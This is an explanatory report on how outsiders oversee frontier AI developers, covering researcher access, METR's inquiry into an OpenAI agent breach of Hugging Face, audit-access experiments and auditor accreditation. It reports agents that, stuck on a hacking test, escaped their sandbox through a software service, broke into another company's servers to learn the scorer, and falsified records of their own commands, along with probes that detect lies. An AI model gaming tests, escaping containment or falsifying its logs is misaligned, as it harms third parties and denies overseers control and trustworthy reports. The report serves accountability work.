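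When users asked about building frontier AI models, another safeguard made Fable 5 give deliberately weakened answers without telling them, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. An open refusal would leave a gap in an evaluator's data, but a secretly weakened answer is worse because it produces a score that looks valid and understates what the model can do.

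Anthropic apologised within a day and made the safeguard visible. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. It warned that more harmless requests might therefore fail while it refined the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges a similar problem with a later classifier, which flagged more routine coding work.

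The effect on safety research is hard to measure. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. But safety researchers send only a small part of that traffic, so the safeguard could have affected a far higher share of their requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the line between building frontier models and studying their safety is blurry. Some researchers reported having to stop work on small experimental models, while others doing similar work reported no trouble.

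### The gap between employees and outsiders

Developers' staff can work with models that the public cannot use, or can use only with safeguards. Anthropic also gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without its strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no date for a formal programme, and that organisations had spent two months lobbying it for access to an earlier version. Few university groups have the resources to lobby for that long.

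Some safety researchers argue that trusted outsiders should have the same access as AI companies' employees, because much safety work takes place outside the companies and will fall behind if only insiders have the best tools. If a new model doubled a researcher's output and outsiders got it six months after employees, then over the first year an employee would do two years' worth of work at the old pace and an outsider would do one and a half. A more powerful model or a longer delay would widen the gap.

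The main reply is that every additional user is another possible security leak. Supporters of access answer that a vetted group much smaller than the company's own staff would add little risk. Others welcome limits on access because these might slow a dangerous race. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued the opposite in a post about Fable 5 that Goldman quotes. He said Anthropic could still use its best model to advance the frontier while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argues in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that academics and non-profit staff should get access without the safeguards, and that checking customers' identities is the only valid concern.

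Researchers have a stronger case for equal access when they study a model than when they use it as a research assistant, because safeguards can hide the abilities they are testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers, where appropriate, to give evaluation teams the version with the fewest safeguards. Researchers who want help with programming or reading can often manage with a slightly weaker model.

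### When attackers claim to be researchers

The main objection to a safe harbour is that attackers could claim it too. Fraudulent accounts are already a problem for developers, and a company that hesitates to suspend a suspicious user may give an attacker more time.

Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal promise depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who never reported a flaw, or who used it to hurt people, would have no protection. This is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event anyway, but less so for accounts, because suspension is meant to stop harm while it is happening and a review weeks later cannot do that.

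The danger depends on what the researcher can access. A technical safe harbour for a public product leaves its safeguards in place, so an attacker who abused it could keep an account longer but would gain no new abilities. Removing the safeguards for someone posing as a researcher would be much more dangerous, so developers would be justified in vetting people first.

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers let universities, government bodies or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance. Each partner would get its own access keys and decide which researchers to approve. The developer could trace any misuse to the partner, which would be responsible for it. The developer would also have fewer applicants to assess, and many researchers could share the fixed cost of a review office. Before this proposal, Meta had shared social media data with outside researchers through the University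 of Michigan.

But a partner that is responsible for misuse has reason to approve only people it knows. A cautious university might back its senior professors and turn away students with unusual projects. Connections at the university would then matter the way connections at the company did before. Small colleges may be unable to afford a review office or accept the liability, and independent researchers, journalists and artists such as Southen may have no institution to ask. Developers might also accept only a few partners and leave out the more critical ones. Longpre and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing power and data with researchers, help choose the partners, and that these include foreign universities.

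A foreign researcher may lose access to a model even with a university's approval. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5, including those it employed. The company suspended the model for everyone to comply, and later restored it.

People without a sponsor would have to rely on appeals. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers publish their criteria, answer applicants within a fixed time, give reasons and, if possible, use independent reviewers. They also sketch a system in which researchers register their plans in advance. A dated plan would help a reviewer distinguish a real study from an excuse invented after a suspension, and an independent researcher would need little more than the time to write it. An attacker could file a false plan, so registration would suit tests of public products better than access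 to models without safeguards.

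## The outside inquiry into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done. The researchers had expertise, good contacts and more computing power than most university groups could buy, so their inquiry is a good test of how much an overseer can find out even with these advantages.

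### How the agents broke in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than it applies to public products, and tried to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could use Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software, to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

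METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet, and by the next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until a week later.

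### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI and METR agreed terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the same outsider to whom Anthropic had given an employee's access. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits, and looked into seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
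2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

The terms excluded most questions about OpenAI's conduct. The researchers could not assess whether its safeguards worked, how far the security damage went, or how well the company investigated the breach and planned its repairs. They also could not examine the agents' use of message boards during training, which began in May, or the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems.

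METR's report gives OpenAI's reasons for several of the limits. The company chose 26 June as the start date because agents first gained administrator control of Artifactory that day, and 13 July as the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. It refused queries to the main model, an unreleased research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because it had deactivated and encrypted that model. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. The company made redactions to protect intellectual property. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

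There was good reason to lock away the main model, since a controlled interface is less reassuring for a model that has just escaped from a controlled environment. The choice of dates is harder to defend. It suits an inquiry into the attack itself, but OpenAI has since disclosed that one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers did a good job but that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

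Outsiders cannot judge the redactions because they cannot see what is missing. METR says that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it says it was aware that a damaging inquiry might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced its judgement calls during drafting and editing. It stands by its findings, but an investigator that depends on developers for future invitations is not fully independent.

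OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits the security company CrowdStrike and other outside advisers with validating key findings. California's attorney general has also announced an investigation.

### What the researchers asked for and what they got

In their January 2026 proposal on access for dangerous-capability tests, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three aspects of access: how deeply an evaluator can examine the model (black-box, grey-box or white-box), how much the evaluator learns about training data and safety measures, and how long the evaluation lasts. A developer can be generous with one and strict with another, as OpenAI was.

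Just before the inquiry began, METR described its requirements for a full investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises them, and the table compares them with what OpenAI provided.

| What a full investigation needs, according to METR | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, the minor participant, but not the main model |
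| Complete records of the agents' actions | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, with drafting between visits |

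The records were much less complete at first. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and began by sharing about 80 transcripts. It added about 200 during that visit, but its staff had selected these, and a later check showed that the whole set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set for the third visit. The researchers learned only then that agents had successfully falsified records of their own commands, and they found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. A report based on the first visit would probably have missed this. OpenAI filled the gaps by providing more data and staff time, and did not have to grant deeper access to a model.

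Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of that model had made up about 5% of the attackers. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

Redaction has since become a wider dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators working inside the company should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that in private talks both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. One person with knowledge of earlier dealings said that the information companies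 most want to protect can be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

The companies also discussed barring evaluators who work inside one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the chance that secrets reach a competitor. It would also restrict small evaluators more than large ones, because a consulting firm can assign different staff to each developer, while a team of three would have to choose one developer.

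In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Few small overseers could meet that standard. Three people in the METR inquiry reconstructed most of a very complicated attack, which suggests the standard is too strict for narrow questions, though it may be right for an audit of a whole company.

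### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the deadline at 15 days, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. A senior official from that office told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI breach "did not meet the threshold".

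The law's definition of an incident explains why. It covers a short list of events, such as death, physical injury and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, and Mission Local notes that these must happen outside an evaluation. The agents were being evaluated when they attacked Hugging Face, and nobody was hurt. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, one of the changes that narrowed the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. The office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

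Excluding evaluations makes sense when a test stays in its sandbox, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a duty to report all of it would overwhelm the state with paperwork and discourage testing. The exclusion is much harder to justify once a test has damaged another company's systems. OpenAI now wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Such a rule would cost outside overseers nothing and would give them a public record to work from, but access to a developer's transcripts would still depend on an invitation or a separate legal power.

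### What outside testing cost in 2026

The researchers estimate that they used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models in six days. That is 400 times the maximum that OpenAI's researcher access programme offered in 2025, and enough to pay for about 42 runs of PaperBench, the research-replication test. An overseer without the developer's support could not have done the same analysis on an ordinary research grant.

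OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the researchers could send text to its models, from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of a word). Testers who check models before release rarely get such treatment. They have little time, and according to Axios, they often share one rate-limited connection with other testers and reach its limit before they can finish a thorough evaluation. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these problems arise because the arrangement is voluntary. Testers "have to stay on their good side," he said, because companies don't have to let them in.

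Building a hard test is expensive too. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company run by Chris Canal, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious software flaws that nobody has made public. Canal said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. At that price, ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before any model took the test. One leading developer told him that its model could search for new flaws on the open internet, a suggestion that looks reckless after the attack on Hugging Face.

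Developers could relax deadlines and rate limits for small testers at little expense, but this would not make computing or undisclosed flaws cheaper. Several groups could split the fixed cost of building a test, but each extra group that holds an undisclosed flaw increases the risk of a leak. It would be safer for one well-secured organisation to keep the test and run it for the others.

### An experiment on how much access an audit needs

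If deep access is hard to get and computing is expensive, an overseer needs to know which matters more. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one can make up for the other. They simulated audits with a probe, a small neural network that receives information about a model and learns to answer the auditor's question. They then varied three resources together:

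- **Access** began with the model's answers alone. The next level added the numerical scores behind those answers, and further levels added the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data** was the number of queries to the model, or of recorded replies.
- **Compute** was the size of the probe, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

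They trained probes on every combination and ran each combination 64 times with different random starting points. The three audit tasks required different kinds of evidence.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's question | How much do average predictions differ between two groups? | Did the developer pass off the answer to another input as the real one? | Is this reply a lie? |
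| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Amount of data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

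**Fairness gap.** More queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, once the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain everything the auditor needs. Basic statistics shows why queries help. If an auditor sends n queries, half for each group, and σ is the typical spread of the answers within a group, the standard error of the estimated difference is

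2σ / √n

Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduces the error from σ to 0.2σ, without any access to the model's inner workings.

In the manipulated-answers task, a dishonest developer swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a similar input that produced the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes that saw only the answers scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to the numerical score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

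For lie detection, the language models had either answered true-or-false questions honestly or followed an instruction to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

These results help settle the disagreement over black-box audits between Casper and colleagues and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which Cen co-wrote. The experiment shows that black-box access is enough to measure a fairness gap but useless for detecting a well-chosen false answer. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier contest in which auditors looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only ordinary access did not.

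### The exchange rate between access and data

Goyal and colleagues plot their results as curves, like the contour lines on a map. Each curve joins the combinations of resources that produce an equally good audit. If the same curve includes deep access with little data and shallow access with much data, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other. The exchange rate is the amount of one resource that replaces a given amount of the other.

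Their average results for lie detection are an example. The figure of 0.73 is the score with 3,000 replies minus the reported gain.

| | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor without access to hidden layers needs 3,000 replies to reach a score of 0.90, while an auditor with access to one hidden layer passes that score with only 100. At that standard, access to one layer replaces at least 2,900 replies. But more replies cannot always make up for a lack of access, since auditors without it did not, on average, reach 0.98 with any amount of data in the experiment.

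The rate also varies between models. Probes that used only the text of replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's model was also the only case where more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule that set the required access from tests on one model could therefore require too much or too little for another.

### What a poor auditor can do with cheap queries

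An auditor with little money and an ordinary account can do good work on questions about outputs, such as whether a hiring model scores women lower than men. The auditor can usually afford a few hundred queries, and sending more substitutes for access that a developer refuses to give.

However, a fairness audit depends on genuine answers, and the manipulation task shows that an auditor who sees only the answers cannot tell whether they are genuine. The cheapest defence is to test the public product unannounced, so that the developer does not know which queries belong to an audit. Krywko also reports that researchers at the non-profit Transluce found that leading models gave slightly more cautious answers when told that the user worked at an AI company, which is another reason to test unannounced. But researchers who test this way through ordinary accounts are those who most need a safe harbour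 against suspension.

Queries are a poor substitute for access to a model's internals when each query is expensive. PaperBench costs about $475 for each of its twenty research papers. At that price, an audit of agents would cost about $1.4 million if it needed 3,000 tasks, compared with $47,500 for 100 tasks. These figures are only illustrative, because no one has measured how many extra tasks would make up for a lack of access in such tests. If the ratio were similar to the one for lie detection, refusing access to a single layer would price out nearly every small auditor.

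The lie-detection result also suggests a less demanding compromise. Almost all the benefit came from one hidden layer, and a developer could supply that layer through a controlled interface, with some risk of reverse engineering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that developers can go well beyond black-box access when they choose to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

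### Limits of the simulated audits

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five input features and invented data, so the exact figures will not carry over to a commercial system. The lie-detection task used real language models, but mostly with lies that the models had been instructed to tell. When Goyal and colleagues tried the probes on other kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For two of the models, the probes did no better than guessing when the model deliberately picked a wrong answer to avoid helping with something harmful. More data often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned the details of the lies they trained on. An auditor with excellent access could still miss a form of deception that was missing from the probes' training data.

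"Compute" in this experiment also means something much narrower than it does in testers' complaints about cost. The largest probe had 200,000 parameters, which an ordinary laptop can handle. The finding that compute helped little with lie detection therefore does not suggest that auditors don't need the expensive computing that agent tests require. The highest level of access also allowed only reading hidden layers, not retraining the model.

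An auditor with little money could not draw these curves alone, because the method needs every level of access from the start and examples with known answers. A developer or a state testing body could draw them once for each type of audit and publish the results. Small auditors would then know which access to ask for and which refusals of access they could make up for with more queries.

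## Approved auditors under the White House Accord and US state laws

The outsiders who studied OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face worked by invitation. Since then, the White House and several states have begun to make outside audits of AI developers routine, so someone has to decide who counts as an auditor. Strict conditions for approval would keep out careless firms but could also keep out universities and charities.

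### What six companies promised

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

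1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

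The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

The text set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
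| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

An auditor may have to sign a contract a month before the company settles the standards it will be judged by. The companies also had only four weeks' notice of the hiring deadline. A company in a hurry will probably choose an auditor it already works with, which favours established firms even though no rule requires companies to hire them.

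### What the Accord leaves open

The Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of independence and no rules on conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a team to examine all its controls, while the other might pay the firm that designed its controls to test one of them.

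The word "hire" implies that the companies will pay the auditors. Unless the companies agree on something else, each will choose and pay its own auditor, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

Under the fourth layer, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, but none of the four layers Mascellino describes requires the company to make them public. This leaves unresolved the dispute Reuters reported in October over who controls what evaluators publish. Stan adds that the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish.

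The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may fill some of these gaps themselves. A standard written only by the audited companies would be easier for them to meet but less convincing to everyone else.

### State laws on audits and auditors

Three states acted on third-party audits in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises their laws. The Coalition campaigns for such rules and advised legislators on several of the bills.

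| | Who is bound | What the law does | Who may audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Commits them to hire an external auditor | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Large frontier developers | Requires an outside audit every year from 2028 | An independent third party |
| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Auditors | Creates a state registry, and has a state agency convene working groups to set standards | Registered auditors only |
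| Virginia (HB 797) | No developer or auditor yet | Orders a study of how to license auditors | To be proposed, possibly in early 2027 |

Illinois has the most extensive publication requirements. Its law sets out what the auditor may see, how long records must be kept and what the developer must publish. It also requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year, which gives auditors written commitments to check. Outsiders without an audit contract can use the same documents.

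The Illinois and California laws affect small overseers differently. Illinois creates demand for audits by placing a duty on developers, while California's AB 1405 limits supply by barring any unregistered person or company from offering or conducting an AI audit. If "audit" means paid work for a client, a doctoral student could test a public chatbot without registering. A broader definition could prohibit even unpaid academic research by people who haven't registered. Five of the six signatories have their headquarters in California, so many of the auditors they hire for the Accord will probably have to register there too.

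The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill in the US House of Representatives. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported in September that few people expected quick federal action, so state law is likely to shape the auditing profession first.

### What it costs to become an approved auditor

The entry cost of accreditation depends on its conditions. An accrediting body might ask for specialist staff, liability insurance, a secure place to work with confidential material, and proof of independence. Suppose, with invented figures, that these cost an auditor $400,000 a year:

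| Condition | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Security and compliance staff | $200,000 |
| Liability insurance | $100,000 |
| Secure room and computers | $75,000 |
| Accreditation fees and quality reviews | $25,000 |

If each audit then costs $100,000 to carry out, a university group with $500,000 a year could do one audit instead of five. A charity with $5 million could do 46 instead of 50. An audit firm with $500 million would lose less than 0.1% of its capacity.

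Strict conflict-of-interest rules could narrow the advantage of large firms, unlike strict rules on facilities and insurance, which would widen it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Disclosure costs almost nothing. A cooling-off period is hard on a team of three, which cannot easily leave a new expert idle or assign that person to another client. But a ban on auditing a company that the auditor also advises would mostly affect large consulting firms, because universities and charities have little consulting income to lose.

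Some form of approval may still be necessary. Suppose a thorough audit costs $300,000 and a superficial one $50,000, and both satisfy the Accord. A developer that only wants to meet the deadline will buy the cheaper one, and careful auditors will have to cut corners or leave the market. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that rules protect careful auditors from being undercut in this way. A-LIGN would benefit from such rules, but a charity that audits carefully would need the same protection.

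Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with endorsements for particular specialities, so a university group could qualify to test for bias without paying for the secure room needed to handle model weights. They also suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract work. If ten groups shared the $400,000 in the example, each would pay $40,000, or 8% of a $500,000 budget. The partners would have to accept some responsibility for one another, since all ten could lose their accreditation if one had a leak or an undisclosed conflict of interest.

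### Which assurance levels a small overseer could deliver

The requirements for an auditor should depend on what the audit is supposed to prove. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor does | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges a particular system | Matches the best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
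| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines the full range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

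A university group or an NGO could carry out an AAL-1 audit on a subject it knows well, if the developer gives it access. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as work based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Most academic testing uses public products, so it falls outside the AAL scale, however good it is. A law that recognised only graded audits would leave out much of the outside research on bias and unequal performance.

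AAL-2 is much harder for a small team. It covers information security, how managers make safety decisions, and models that the company uses only internally. The terms of the July inquiry at OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and conduct, the kind of thing an AAL-2 audit would examine. An NGO like METR could probably lead such an audit if partners supplied the security and governance expertise. A university group could contribute a specialist part.

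Nobody can yet deliver the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for the research needed to reach them. If only the developers' chosen partners take part in the early trials, those partners will have a long head start when the methods are ready.

Audits at every level also need frequent updating, because AI systems change so often that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated checks in between. This would make audits much more useful than a yearly report, but it would require staff on call all year, which a group that depends on one research grant can seldom provide.

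### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City has tried compulsory audits with a low barrier to entry for auditors. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones.

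The auditor's main calculation is simple. For a tool that selects candidates, the impact ratio of a group is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

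An audit of this kind needs records of past decisions and basic statistics, but no access to a model's inner workings. The city's rules bar auditors who helped develop or use the tool or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but they do not require accreditation. The law does not set a fee or require anyone to disclose what an audit costs, so prices are poorly documented. Several employers that use the same tool can rely on one audit, and so split the cost, if they contribute their own data.

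Very few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024). The students found 18 audit reports, or about 5%, and 13 notices. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because the rules cover a tool only if it carries decisive weight in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer can conclude that it needs no audit because a human recruiter has the final say, and outsiders cannot distinguish this from a violation. This discretion may also explain the good scores, since employers with bad results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

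For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create a working audit regime. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about what a legitimate audit was. The two research teams shared members, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had been separate. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller also found weak enforcement. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

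The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that the law was too narrow to change what employers did. This explanation is more persuasive than blaming unqualified auditors. Accreditation might have settled the disagreement over what an audit is, but it would not have affected employers that never hired an auditor. Illinois avoids part of this problem if its definition of a large developer leaves little room for interpretation. The Accord avoids it by naming six companies, though it has no fines.

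### Who can be trusted to audit

Established audit firms argue that trust comes from professional standards. Desai says her industry has spent decades developing rules on competence, independence and quality in financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of auditors' work. She also cites an early combined service, in which the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC pair a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

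Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and traditional auditors each lack some of the necessary expertise. She also warns that audits must not be too expensive for smaller developers, but doesn't raise the same concern about smaller auditors. Firms that are already accredited would gain most if developers had to use accredited auditors.

Specialist evaluators, like the accountants, have an interest in who qualifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many co-authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, all of which assess AI systems or could win work under the scheme the paper proposes. The proposal may still be right despite these interests.

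Critics have objected to the evaluators' personal ties. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Others criticize the groups' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI risk. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR.

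METR answers that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the inquiry had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to test its models. Both replies are reasonable, but the conflict remains. Disclosure and a cooling-off period would address it better than excluding everyone with a connection, because exclusion might leave hardly anyone who understands the models. The contractor Booz Allen, which also evaluates AI for clients, says many evaluations measure only performance and miss faults such as how often a model writes insecure code. Developers could therefore choose an auditor with no ties to the safety movement and still get a poor audit.

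Civil-society groups worry more about what audits will be used for. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that experts still find it very hard to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure. An accredited auditor can follow every procedure and still certify a model on the basis of a poor test. If courts or customers then treated the certificate as proof of care, a person harmed by the model could be worse off than without an audit.

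Placing auditors inside a company for long periods, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September, could also make them less independent. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also said that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Rotating auditors would reduce that risk, but it requires replacements, which large firms already employ and small groups could provide only by taking turns.

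Amodei also reserved Anthropic's right to remove information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The two can be hard to separate, because a description of a weak safeguard can both embarrass the company and help an attacker. Edwards expects commercial and political interests to influence these decisions. An outside reviewer with access to the full report could settle disputes without making the sensitive details public. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the public gets a redacted report while the board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full text.

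### A clearinghouse between developers and auditors

Most of these disputes arise because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal body to stand between them. It would do four things:

1. Oversee AI audit firms under direct government supervision.
2. Accredit auditors against clear minimum standards.
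3. Collect fees from developers that opt in, and use them to pay for audits and support new auditors.
4. Assign an auditor to each audit, so that the developer cannot choose.

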